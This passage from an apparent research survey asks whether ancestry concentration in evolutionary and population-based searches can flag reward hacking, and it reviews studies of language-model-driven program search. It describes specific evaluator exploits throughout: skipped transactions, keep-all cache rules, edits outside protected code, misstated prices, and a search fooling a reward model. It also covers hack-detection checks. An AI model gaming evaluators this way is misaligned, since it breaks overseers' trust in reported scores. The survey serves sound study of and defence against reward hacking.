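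The test problems were new, but they were scored by largely the same checking programs that had supplied the training rewards, so the evaluator was not held out. Before the main experiments, the researchers fixed several faults in the puzzles and their checkers. In two arithmetic games, the checker had accepted forbidden operators, which the paper describes as enabling reward hacking. In a sliding-tile puzzle, about half of the boards had been unsolvable, so always answering "no solution" earned about half of the available score.

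An alarm based on ancestry concentration could easily have missed such simple tricks. All eight models train on the same rewards, so each could learn to answer "no solution" without copying another. Their validation scores would then rise together, and no model would fall far enough behind to be replaced.

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a single model that both wrote and solved programming problems. It came to solve nearly all of its own problems, some as trivial as multiplying a number by three. No models were copied, so a family tree would not have revealed this. The researchers then used four "teachers" to write problems and four "students" to solve them, and regularly replaced the lowest-rated member of each group.

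The population earned lower rewards in training but did better on separate tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, its members solved 27.0% on average, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Separating the teacher and student roles probably accounts for most of the improvement, since one of each was enough to prevent the collapse.

No study appears to have tested whether family trees in population-based training can reveal reward hacking. The Enigmata puzzles would suit this test because the faults in the original checkers are known. Xu and colleagues have compared independent models trained with the original and corrected checkers. Researchers could train populations with each set of checkers, record every copy, and score all the models with the corrected set. If C rose no faster with the faulty checkers than with the corrected ones, ancestry would be of little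 use for detecting those faults.

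## Genetic programming: family-tree diversity as a predictor of success

Genetic programming evolves computer programs by randomly mutating and recombining them, then selecting those that do best on a set of tests. It is an older relative of program search driven by language models. Researchers in the field have recorded complete family trees of programs and asked whether a tree's shape predicts how well a search will do. Wide trees predict success in some settings, but some of the narrowest trees on record come from searches that were succeeding.

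### Two measures of family-tree diversity

Phylogenetic diversity measures how far apart the current candidates lie in the family tree. One measure, mean pairwise distance, is the number of steps from one candidate back to its nearest shared ancestor with another and forward to that other candidate, averaged over all pairs. Another measure, evolutionary distinctiveness, gives each candidate a score. It takes each branch on the path from the root to the candidate, divides the branch's length by the number of current candidates that descend from it, and adds up the results.

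In *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021) use two small populations to show that a population's variety does not determine how closely its members are related. In the table, which adapts their example, both trees start from one ancestor three generations ago.

| Population | Distinct behaviours | Mean pairwise distance | Mean evolutionary distinctiveness |
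|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs with the same parent | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Two programs whose lineages split at the start | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The five siblings share two branches of length 1, and each also has its own branch of length 1, so each scores 1/5 + 1/5 + 1 = 1.4. They look more varied than the other two programs but are much more closely related.

Mean pairwise distance is closely tied to ancestry concentration. Let C_g be the concentration measured g generations back. If each candidate has one parent and each generation replaces the last, the mean pairwise distance between N candidates is

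2 × N/(N − 1) × Σ (1 − C_g), summed from g = 0 until C_g reaches 1.

For the five siblings, C_0 is 0.2 and C_1 is 1, which gives 2 × 5/4 × 0.8 = 2. A tree that narrows faster therefore has a shorter mean distance.

In practice, the two measures can give conflicting results because researchers often calculate distances between distinct types of candidate and ignore how common each type is. Suppose 990 of 1,000 programs belong to one type and ten to a distant one, and each type descends from its own founder. The distance between the types is the same as if they had 500 programs each, but C is 0.98 instead of 0.5.

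### Predicting later fitness

Hernandez and colleagues compared five ways of choosing parents:

- Random selection ignores the scores.
- Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and picks the best of them.
- Fitness sharing does the same, but first marks down candidates that resemble many others.
- Eco-EA pays a bonus for each subtask a candidate performs, and the bonus shrinks as more of the population performs that subtask.
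- Lexicase selection puts the tests in a new random order for each choice of parent. It keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first test, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one is left or the tests run out.

Most of the analysis concerns an artificial problem called the exploration diagnostic. A candidate is a list of 50 numbers between 0 and 25. Its score is the sum of the largest number and the numbers after it, stopping before the first increase. A shorter list of 4, 9, 7, 2, 5 would score 9 + 7 + 2 = 18. Only a list whose largest number comes first can reach the maximum score, so a population that settles on a later starting point gets stuck below the maximum. Each method had 50 runs, each evolving 500 candidates for 500,000 generations.

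Lexicase selection came close to the maximum score and kept the most family-tree diversity. Among the four methods that use scores, those that ended with more of this diversity also tended to end with higher scores, while the number of distinct behaviours showed no such pattern. Four methods is a small sample, and random selection doesn't fit the pattern, since it kept more family-tree diversity than tournament selection or fitness sharing but had the worst scores of all.

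Diversity and fitness also affect each other over time, so the researchers calculated transfer entropy. This is the information that diversity k generations ago gives about fitness now, beyond what fitness k generations ago already gave:

I(fitness now; diversity k generations ago | fitness k generations ago).

Suppose fitness is at the same level at many moments, half with high diversity and half with low. If fitness always rises after the high-diversity moments and never after the low-diversity ones, the transfer entropy from diversity to fitness is one bit. If past fitness already determines present fitness, the transfer entropy is zero.

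Under lexicase selection, Eco-EA and fitness sharing, family-tree diversity was substantially more informative about later fitness than the number of distinct behaviours, even tens of thousands of generations ahead. This comparison used transfer entropy, which measures prediction and not causation, so a third factor could drive both family-tree diversity and fitness.

The study's online supplement, *Chapter 2 Exploration Diagnostic*, repeats the analysis using the maximum distance between types instead of the mean. Under random selection, where scores had no influence on who reproduced, family-tree diversity predicted success better than behavioural diversity in every comparison at time lags of up to 10,000 generations. Some of its predictive power must therefore come from something other than helping selection find better candidates. A widely spread population may be more likely to contain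 an unusually good candidate by luck. A slowly changing measure can also look predictive because it partly reflects how long the run has lasted. Under tournament selection, the number of distinct behaviours was the better predictor at most lags.

Both kinds of diversity predicted fitness much less well on the other four problems, which were counting odd numbers, performing logic operations, sorting 30 values and optimizing strings of bits whose positions interact. Family-tree diversity was still the better predictor wherever there was a discernible difference.

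### Narrow trees in successful runs

An alarm has to work on individual runs, and the evidence for that is weaker. Among runs using the same selection method, Hernandez and colleagues found no consistent correlation between family-tree diversity and fitness on the exploration diagnostic. A pilot experiment had shown a strong positive correlation for lexicase selection, but it disappeared when they repeated the runs with new random seeds.

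For Eco-EA the correlation was negative. Its runs kept almost as much family-tree diversity as lexicase runs until late in the experiment, when diversity crashed. The supplement attributes the crash to selective sweeps, in which the descendants of one favoured candidate take over the population. By the end, the runs had split into two groups. The group with more diverse family trees had lower fitness, probably because those runs had not yet found a solution good enough to set off a sweep. A rule that flagged the Eco-EA runs with the least diverse family trees would therefore have picked out the fitter ones.

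Tournament selection also produced narrow trees, but after fitness had levelled off. Family-tree diversity then fell almost to zero, and in the final generation no two types were more than two steps apart. Even so, these populations contained more distinct behaviours than those under random selection. The supplement suggests that many of these behaviours came from one-off mutants, like the five siblings in the table but on a larger scale.

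Biologists face the same mismatch when they use family trees to estimate how varied a group of species is. *Formal links between feature diversity and phylogenetic diversity* gives rapid evolution of some features over short periods as one reason family-tree diversity and feature diversity can differ. An exploit that takes a single mutation would be such a feature.

### One parent for most of a generation

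*Using Graph Databases to Explore the Dynamics of Genetic Programming Runs* (McPhee, Donatucci and Helmuth, 2015) gives the most detailed record of an honest takeover. The researchers stored every parent–child link from 100 runs with lexicase selection and 100 with tournament selection. Each program had to print a text with its spaces replaced by line breaks and return the number of non-space characters. The printed text and the number were tested separately on 100 training examples, which made 200 tests. A program passed all of them in 57 of the lexicase runs and 13 of the tournament runs.

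In one lexicase run, 45 programs solved the task in generation 87, and all 45 shared a parent. That program was a parent of 934 of the generation's 1,000 programs, and the only parent of 848. If a program's ancestry is divided equally between its parents, the shared parent accounts for 89% of the generation's ancestry, and C measured one generation back is about 0.79. Choosing parents at random would give a C of about 0.002.

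This dominant parent ranked 765th of 1,000 by total error. It was right on 194 tests but returned no number on four others, each of which added 1,000 points to its error. Its own parent printed every text perfectly but never returned a number, so it ranked 971st. The dominant line was a mutation or two away from a correct program, but an observer who saw C jump to 0.79 and found that the line had recently ignored half the task might well have suspected an exploit.

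Such events were common under lexicase selection. Each generation had about 1,700 parent selections, and in half of the 100 runs at least one program received more than 900 of them in a single generation. Tournament selection spreads these selections much more evenly. In the tournament run that McPhee and colleagues examined closely, no program ever had more than 24 children. That run's single winning program had 63 ancestors ten generations back, while the 45 winners of the lexicase run had only 22 between them.

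### Does the concentration help?

In *The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016) tested whether hyperselection, the heavy use of one parent, explains lexicase selection's success. They ran nine programming problems 100 times each, with 1,000 programs per generation. A program is hyperselected at the 5% level if it receives at least 5% of the parent selections in its generation.

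Tournament selection practically rules this out. With tournaments of seven, the best program of 1,000 enters, and therefore wins, only about 0.7% of them. Lexicase selection has no such limit, since a program that does best on every test would win every time.

Helmuth and colleagues separated successful lexicase runs from unsuccessful ones for five problems. The table gives the average number of programs hyperselected at the 5% level per 100 generations.

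| Problem | Successful runs of 100 | Rate in successful runs | Rate in unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Double Letters | 6 | 72 | 28 |
| Mirror Image | 78 | 27 | 15 |
| Vector Average | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| X-Word Lines | 8 | 47 | 9 |

Hyperselection was more frequent in the successful runs on all five problems, so a simple alarm based on it would have flagged successful runs more often than failed ones. This doesn't mean that hyperselection caused the success. A nearly correct program will beat most others on most tests, so hyperselection may just occur when a solution is close. Several of the rates are also based on fewer than ten successful runs.

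To separate cause from side effect, the researchers built a version of lexicase selection without hyperselection. In each generation, it makes 2,000 trial selections by the lexicase rule and ranks programs by how often it picks them. It then chooses the actual parents through tournaments based on that ranking. The same programs were still selected most often, but none received as much as 5% of the selections.

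The modified method solved the problems in 333 of 900 runs, compared with 296 for ordinary lexicase selection and 86 for tournament selection. It did not differ significantly from the ordinary version on any single problem. Lexicase selection therefore succeeds because of which programs it favours, and the extreme concentration is a side effect that neither helps nor harms much. *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2020) describes these programs as specialists, which can have high errors on some tests if they have low errors on others.

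Behavioural diversity also recovered quickly in three runs that Helmuth and colleagues plotted. The number of distinct error patterns dropped sharply after a hyperselection event, then returned to normal within a matter of generations. C measured from before the event would not reflect this recovery.

Lexicase selection could also preserve an exploit without narrowing ancestry. Suppose a program uses a flaw in one of 200 tests to get the best result on it, but falls short of the best on every other test. Lexicase selection will pick it only when the flawed test comes first, which happens 0.5% of the time. Descendants with the same exploit share that 0.5%, so the line could last for the whole run with almost no effect on C.

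### Using ancestry to fill in missing scores

Some methods use the family tree during the search. *Introducing Phylogenetics in Search-based Software Engineering* (Blasco, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) adds an operation based on the tree to evolutionary search for software engineering. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (Lalejini, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) reduces testing by running each program on only a sample of the tests. It fills in each missing result from the program's nearest ancestor, or nearest relative, that was run on that test.

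They tried this on four programming problems, with two ways of sampling tests and four sample sizes, making 32 comparisons. Borrowing ancestors' scores raised the success rate in nine comparisons, lowered it in three and made no significant difference in 20. The effects could be large in either direction. With 1% of the tests, one version solved a problem about finding medians in 22 of 30 runs with borrowed scores and in none without them. With 5% of the tests, another solved the Fizz Buzz problem, a simple exercise in divisibility, in two of 30 runs with borrowed scores and in 20 without them.

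Lalejini and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimates can lead the search to select poor candidates. If an ancestor passed a test through an exploit, its descendants could inherit the passing score even if a mutation had removed the exploit. Scoring errors would then match ancestry more closely than they match the exploit itself, and C could rise because the method treats relatives as equally good.

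### Other causes of a narrow tree

The structure of the population also affects the tree. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson, 2024) measured these effects in simulations where the cause was known. In the simplest, each of 32,768 candidates was a single number, and higher numbers were fitter. The baseline used tournaments of two. Other versions used tournaments of one (which amounts to no selection) or four, or divided the population among 1,024 islands with little migration between them.

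Strengthening selection, weakening it and confining it to islands all lowered mean pairwise distance, which the researchers counted in tree nodes rather than generations. A low value therefore couldn't show which change had occurred. Mean evolutionary distinctiveness was somewhat more helpful, since it fell under strong selection and rose in the other two cases. But it also fell when the population was split into niches, where candidates competed only with others of their own kind.

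Some effects also changed direction in Avida, a system of self-copying programs, when the researchers used distinct genomes instead of individual programs as the unit of ancestry. Moreno and colleagues conclude that their results offer no straightforward way to tell the causes apart, and that comparisons between trees need to account for population size and length of history. A baseline from random scores would therefore need the same islands, migration and unit of ancestry as the search.

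### Success on a trusted score

None of these experiments measured reward hacking. On the exploration diagnostic, the score defines success, so the proxy and true reward are identical and no sweep can result from exploiting a difference between them. These studies can show how often a warning based on ancestry concentration would be false, but not how often it would detect an exploit.

The programming problems come closer, because selection uses training tests and Helmuth and colleagues count a run as successful only if its program also passes unseen tests. A program that passes the training tests but fails the unseen ones has gained proxy reward without the general ability the tests were meant to measure. But the researchers did not compare the shape of the family tree with the gap between scores on the two sets of tests.

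Their figures allow a rough comparison of the two selection methods. On the task of replacing spaces with line breaks, McPhee and colleagues report that 57 lexicase runs and 13 tournament runs passed all the training tests. Helmuth and colleagues report 51 and 8 that also passed the unseen tests. If both papers describe the same runs, which neither states, then 6 of the 57 lexicase successes and 5 of the 13 tournament successes failed the unseen tests. Lexicase selection, which often gave most of a generation the same parent, would then have had the smaller share of false successes. However, the numbers are small, and the two methods differ in much more than ancestry concentration.

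A better test would stay within one selection method. It would measure C in the generations before the winning program appeared, and compare runs whose winners passed the unseen tests with runs whose winners failed them. McPhee and colleagues have already recorded the genealogies needed. But this task had only about six lexicase failures, so the test would have to include other problems to detect anything but a large difference.

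## Evolutionary coding agents: lineages, overfitting and evaluator exploits

Evolutionary coding agents are a newer form of genetic programming in which a language model writes the changes to each program. A model can make larger and better-aimed changes than random mutation, including changes that exploit flaws in the evaluator. Several studies describe these exploits in enough detail to ask whether they spread through one family of programs or appear in many families at once.

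### What the recorded parent leaves out

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* explains that a user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem description, an initial program and an evaluation function. In systems of this kind, comments in the initial program mark the block of code that the model may rewrite. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on the same design, notes that people also have to make the evaluator unhackable by hand. The system then repeatedly rewrites and scores programs, storing each new one with a link to its parent.

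The prompt for each rewrite usually contains other programs besides the parent. In experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, added the three highest-scoring programs and two more for diversity. The model can borrow from any of these, but a family tree built from parent links doesn't show it. An exploit that ranks first could therefore appear in the prompts for unrelated programs and spread to their lineages without raising C, the ancestry concentration. Exploits could also spread in Vesper, where agents can look up earlier attempts from every island in a database. Nobody appears to have measured how often exploits spread in these ways.

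### Islands and archives

Many of these systems divide the population into islands, as Vesper does. A program that quickly becomes the top scorer on one island can't become a parent on another until the system copies it there. This is meant to keep the whole search from settling early on one high-scoring program.

The delay can be short. Vesper arranges its five islands in a ring and copies each island's best programs to the adjacent islands after every 50 new programs. If the copies go to both neighbours, a hack reaches three islands at the first exchange and all five at the second, within 100 programs of appearing. Vesper's runs with the stronger of its two models averaged between 338 and 742 programs, depending on settings.

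If an exploit's family fills one of five equal islands, it adds only (1/5)² = 0.04 to C for the whole population, although C within that island is 1. Calculating C for each island separately would therefore be better, but small islands lose founders quickly by chance, so C can reach 1 there without an exploit. Suppose an island holds five programs, and for each new one the system picks a parent at random and then discards one of the six at random. All five will descend from a single founder after 24 new programs on average. Even in the shortest of those runs, each of Vesper's islands received about 68 new programs.

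Some systems also keep a MAP-Elites archive, a grid like RankEvolve's with one program in each cell. An exploit can then displace only the program in its own cell until its descendants change enough to enter other cells.

Variety of this kind doesn't protect the evaluator from being exploited. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A reward model scored the responses, and the search began to favour prompts that made the reward model misclassify safe responses as unsafe. The researchers replaced the reward model with a judge that compared responses, which was harder to exploit.

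### An exploit that filled the top ranks

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest report of a takeover. It covers 600 runs of 200 iterations, with 40 runs for each of three program-search systems on each of five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The evaluator didn't check that a schedule included all of them, and the highest-scoring program placed only three. In the worst-affected run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

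A takeover by one family would produce this pattern, but so would an exploit that spread through prompts. Oved and colleagues attribute the spread to selection but don't show a family tree. If the 69 programs formed a single family among 200 candidates, they would add about 0.12 to C over the whole run, and probably much more in its later generations.

The exploit made one system, AdaEvolve, appear to score five times as high as independent sampling for the same number of tokens. After the researchers removed the exploits, its advantage was 2%. Across all the tasks, the three systems beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, so independent sampling, which has no lineages, did almost as well on many tasks.

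The transaction exploit produced the best program in only 3 of 120 runs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs instead of GPT-5 mini, none of the 118 winners used it, but a difference that small could be chance. In another task, PRISM, programs scheduled requests to language models, and the scorer could accept a program that served only 2% of the requests. The best program failed a check for this kind of omission in 22 of 120 PRISM runs. Separate runs don't exchange programs, so these failures can't all descend from one discovery.

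### Vesper with and without a check for hacks

Exploits can also recur within a single run, as Vesper's circle-packing experiments show. When the system had no check for hacks, they scored above 10 billion. With the check on, a second agent reads each new program after evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs can't become parents.

The table compares the two settings for GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Each condition had two runs. The scores are the best valid result from either run, and the other figures are averages.

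| Model | Agents can search the database | Best score, check on | Best score, check off | Programs, check on | Programs, check off | Flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 | 0% |

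The valid scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that the check improved the stronger model's results. With the check on, the stronger model's best score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other, and the weaker model's was lower in both. The researchers attribute the weaker model's lower scores to the check using tokens that could have gone to new programs. That can't explain much, because the weaker model produced only 3% and 8% fewer programs with the check on. Each condition had only two runs, so the differences could easily be luck.

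To find the best valid score with the check off, the researchers discarded every score above 3. Circles that fit inside a unit square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88, so every discarded score was invalid. A subtler hack, such as letting the circles overlap slightly, could pass this filter. On most tasks nobody knows the maximum possible score, so this kind of filter isn't available and a check that reads the code would be more useful.

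The weaker model's highest raw scores without the check were 2.63598 and 2.63586, so it produced no hacks with impossible scores. Its rate of 0% therefore wasn't caused by the checking agent, which ran on the same model, missing hacks of that kind. The researchers' broader conclusion that more capable models hack more often rests on two models and one task.

The flagged programs are also evidence that the search invents hacks repeatedly. A flagged program can't become a parent, so these hacks can't have inherited the trick from one another, unless some descend from a hack that the check missed. The average run without database searches still had 26 flagged programs among 338. Islands would not confine hacking at that rate. If the rate is steady, an island that adds ten programs before the first exchange has a 56% chance of producing its own hack.

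How well an ancestry alarm works depends on how often new programs invent the exploit relative to how quickly one family can take over. If each new program invents it with probability u, and a takeover requires T new programs, about uT more inventions will occur during the takeover. At Vesper's rate of 7.8%, a takeover requiring 100 programs would include about eight more inventions. If those eight families and the original shared the population equally, C would be only 0.11, even if every program were a hack. An exploit that arises once in 10,000 programs would almost always spread from a single founder.

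### One missing check, exploited three times

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the same exploit arose in separate runs of a search for rules that drop tokens from a language model's working memory, called the key-value cache. Each candidate program scores the cached tokens and returns the positions of those to keep. It should arrange the positions so that the k best come last, then take the last k.

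The researchers ran four searches of 500 iterations from the same initial program, varying the number of islands, the population size and the randomness of the model's output. In two of the searches, the model deleted the instruction to take only the last k positions. The programs then returned every position, so they dropped nothing from memory. The evaluator didn't count the positions it received.

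In a full test that called for dropping 88% of the memory, both programs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for uncompressed memory. With the instruction restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0. The exploit had made a mediocre rule and a very poor one look equally good. The project's best rule scored 84.6.

No programs passed between the runs, so neither exploit descended from the other. But the runs weren't fully independent, because they shared an initial program, a random seed and the model that wrote the changes. One short deletion could turn a correct program into the exploit, and this could happen in any lineage with that line of code.

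The same deletion produced the hack at iteration 1264 of the project's 1,500-iteration run, this time in code outside the editable block. The best program at iteration 1073 was sound. It combined three measures of the attention each token receives and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the project's best rule. The hack came from another lineage on an unrelated island, scored 95.6, and replaced it as the best program.

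The search tool did not enforce the markers around the editable block, and its standard prompt didn't mention them. Earlier in the run, an edit on another island had changed code outside the block, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to five. The protected code stayed intact in the sound program's lineage only by accident.

C would have given no warning when the exploit appeared, because one new program hardly changes it when the population limit is 600. The exploit could do no better than keep the whole memory, so its score was only about 5% higher than the sound program's. A search that chose parents in proportion to score would have given it few extra children. Unlike Vesper's exploit, which scored 10 billion, this one could have remained in the population for a long time without taking over.

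Although the exploit recurred across runs, the programs that used it within a single run might still have all descended from one program. The exploit became the best program in three of the five runs, which total 3,500 iterations. If the model independently produces it about three times per 3,500 iterations, the chance of a second independent appearance during a takeover lasting 100 programs is only about 8%.

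AlphaEvolve users have found other flaws that any lineage could exploit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports loopholes in verifiers that checked only separate points when a requirement, such as positivity, had to hold everywhere. A candidate could pass these checks while violating the requirement between the points.

The task in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) was to find a quantity that falls when a geometric procedure makes real progress. In the first few runs, programs exploited the set-up by using signals that only track time, such as a count of the objects created so far. Revising the set-up until it matched the mathematical goal took more time than any other part of the project.

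Exploits of the same weakness can look different. In *Harmony Harness*, the self-modifying agents that hard-coded features of their test tasks made different assumptions about the kind of memory error they would encounter, so comparing their code might miss what they had in common.

### Ancestry and overfitting in EvoTrace

A direct test of ancestry concentration as a warning sign requires family trees and a second measure of quality. One public dataset, EvoTrace, has both. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four search frameworks with five language models, on six mathematical tasks and ten problems from AtCoder programming contests. The dataset contains 10,672 programs with their scores, prompts and parents.

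The best program in each run had a short lineage, with a median of 6 steps back to the initial program on the mathematical tasks and 4 on the contest problems. Since a typical run produced about 100 programs, most programs were on branches that contributed nothing to the best one. The median run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through on the mathematical tasks and halfway through on the contest problems.

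Such short lineages make C hard to measure. In the particle-filter example, tracing ancestry back ten generations gave a useful baseline, but here it would usually go past the initial program. On the contest problems, even four generations would often lead back to that program, and C would then be close to 1 whether or not the search was exploiting anything. The longest usable window for these trees is about two or three generations. The baseline would also differ between frameworks, because GEPA rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs while the other three accepted all of theirs.

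The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which AtCoder uses for judging. Pelleriti and colleagues took each program that set a new public-test record during a run and scored it on the private tests. The table shows the outcomes for 30 run-problem pairs.

| Framework | Pairs scored | Improved on both sets of tests | Improved publicly, got worse privately | No private change |
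|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Public gains were therefore as likely to come with a private loss as with a private gain. Six of the nine losses were small, at 69 rating points or fewer, and the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The counts are slightly uncertain because the paper's breakdown by problem has 35 results and one more private gain than these counts. The paper describes two frameworks as overfitting on at least 30% of their problems, but by the counts in the table, three did.

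Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. On one problem, private scores fell for three of the four frameworks, while on three other problems they fell for none. With at most four results per problem, though, differences of this size could arise by chance. Frameworks could also differ on the same problem. On one, OpenEvolve's private score rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

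The paper doesn't compare ancestry with overfitting, although its data would allow it. Researchers could calculate C over the two generations before each final winner, subtract each framework's neutral baseline, and compare the nine pairs that overfitted with the nine that improved. With groups this small, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Researchers could also look in each run for the step where the private score fell while the public score rose, and check whether the family responsible then expanded.

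EvoReplay, a companion tool, reruns parts of a recorded search. Pelleriti and colleagues used it to study 36 programs that had set a new record, giving a model each program's original prompt ten more times. The median replay reached 76% of the original score, almost always with different code. Much of a breakthrough therefore comes from the prompt, and the model may receive a similar prompt when it rewrites the same parent again. Replaying the prompt that led to an exploit would show whether the model readily produces the exploit from that prompt or did so by a rare accident.

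A lineage might also regain an exploit it had lost. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations. An exploit that returned this way would share an old ancestor with earlier copies, but its immediate parent could be free of the exploit.

### Google's guidance

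Google publishes advice on reward hacking for people who use AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes three risks:

- If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one term and ignore the others. The remedy is to lower that term's weight, which may take two or three trial runs.
- If breaking a constraint only costs a penalty, the search may accept the penalty. The user should raise it substantially and, if that fails, state in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.
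- The search may exploit the evaluator through rounding errors or leaked test data. The guidance recommends fixed random seeds during the search and a test of the winners on held-out data afterwards.

It also lists some general precautions. Users should reject programs that call certain system functions, confirm that code outside the editable block hasn't changed, and run each evolved function twice on the same input to check that the output is identical. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. The scoring code should be in a separate file that the model can't see.

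Some of this advice addresses the exploits described above, though none of it involves ancestry. Checking the protected code would have caught the program at iteration 1264. Contrary to the advice to hide the scoring code, Vesper's initial files included the evaluation code, and its agents had unrestricted access to the files in their workspace. By contrast, Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the winners of 120 circle-packing runs, in which the evaluator itself validated each packing.

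In several cases, held-out data would not have been enough to expose the exploit. In Cloudcast, another task in the study by Oved and colleagues, programs had to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted, so a program could misstate the prices. Running the program again gave the same false cost. The table shows which exploits new test cases would expose if the evaluator stayed the same.

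| Exploit | Would new test cases expose it? | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the public contest tests | Yes | Score the program on private tests |
| Keeping the whole memory | No | Count the positions that the program returns |
| Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | No | Count the transactions in the schedule |
| Misstating network prices | No | Compare the submitted network with the real one |

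In the last three cases, the evaluator fails to enforce a requirement, and it would fail the same way on new data. A held-out evaluator therefore has to test the requirements independently as well as use different examples.

These checks don't have to run on every program. Oved and colleagues re-ran a candidate only if it scored higher than the best program that had passed so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. This protects the final answer, but they applied it to old logs, so it couldn't undo the effect of exploits on which programs became parents. Running the check during the search would prevent that effect.

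Some AlphaEvolve users already look at their programs' family trees. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Their dashboard showed the tree alongside scores and pictures of the mathematical objects the programs constructed. The mathematicians used these together to judge whether a branch was making real progress and to stop runs that were exploiting loopholes. The study didn't measure how much the tree helped. Apart from the score chart, they relied most on the constructed objects and the pictures of them.

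## Archives of self-modifying agents

Some searches evolve the coding agent itself, which consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as its tools, prompts and working routine. An older agent produces a new one by editing its own code. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice, and in *Darwin Gödel Machine* they tested each change on coding benchmarks instead.

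A change that lowers the score may still be a step towards a better agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code, including weak ones, and almost any of them can become a parent later. This approach, called open-ended search, is meant to avoid settling on one line of descent.

### How the archive chooses parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents in four steps:

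1. Exclude any agent with a perfect score.
2. Convert each remaining agent's score α, the fraction of tasks it solved, into s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))). This is an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply around a score of 50%.
3. Divide s by 1 + n, where n is the number of the agent's children that can still edit code.
4. Draw parents at random, with probabilities proportional to the results.

The table applies the rule to an invented archive of four agents.

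| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 6% |

An agent with many children is selected less often than others, even some with lower scores. But this penalty applies only to the parent, so a successful family can still grow quickly. If the third agent's four children also score 50% and have no children yet, the family's total weight is 2.1, compared with 0.5 for the childless agent in the first row.

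Chance alone eventually raises ancestry concentration (C) to 1 in a population of fixed size, but not in the archive, because the archive never deletes agents. Suppose the first ten agents are the founders, each later agent counts as a descendant of its nearest ancestor among them, and the search picks every parent uniformly at random. The expected value of C is then 0.16 when the archive holds 40 agents, and it never exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, however long the search runs. The penalty for having children would lower these expected values slightly.

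Because agents stay in the archive permanently, a takeover can also be hard to see in C. If the 21st agent uses an exploit and every later agent descends from it, its family makes up half of a 40-agent archive but contributes only 0.25 to C. Calculating C over only the ten latest additions avoids this. The neutral baseline is then 0.26, and a complete takeover gives 1.

### A wide search with a productive ancestor

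After 80 rounds of self-modification, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives the best scores, with Polyglot results from a 50-task subset.

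| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap between it and the version that always picks the highest scorer is probably not due to chance.

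Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet their lineage went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that always picked the highest scorer would probably have abandoned that lineage.

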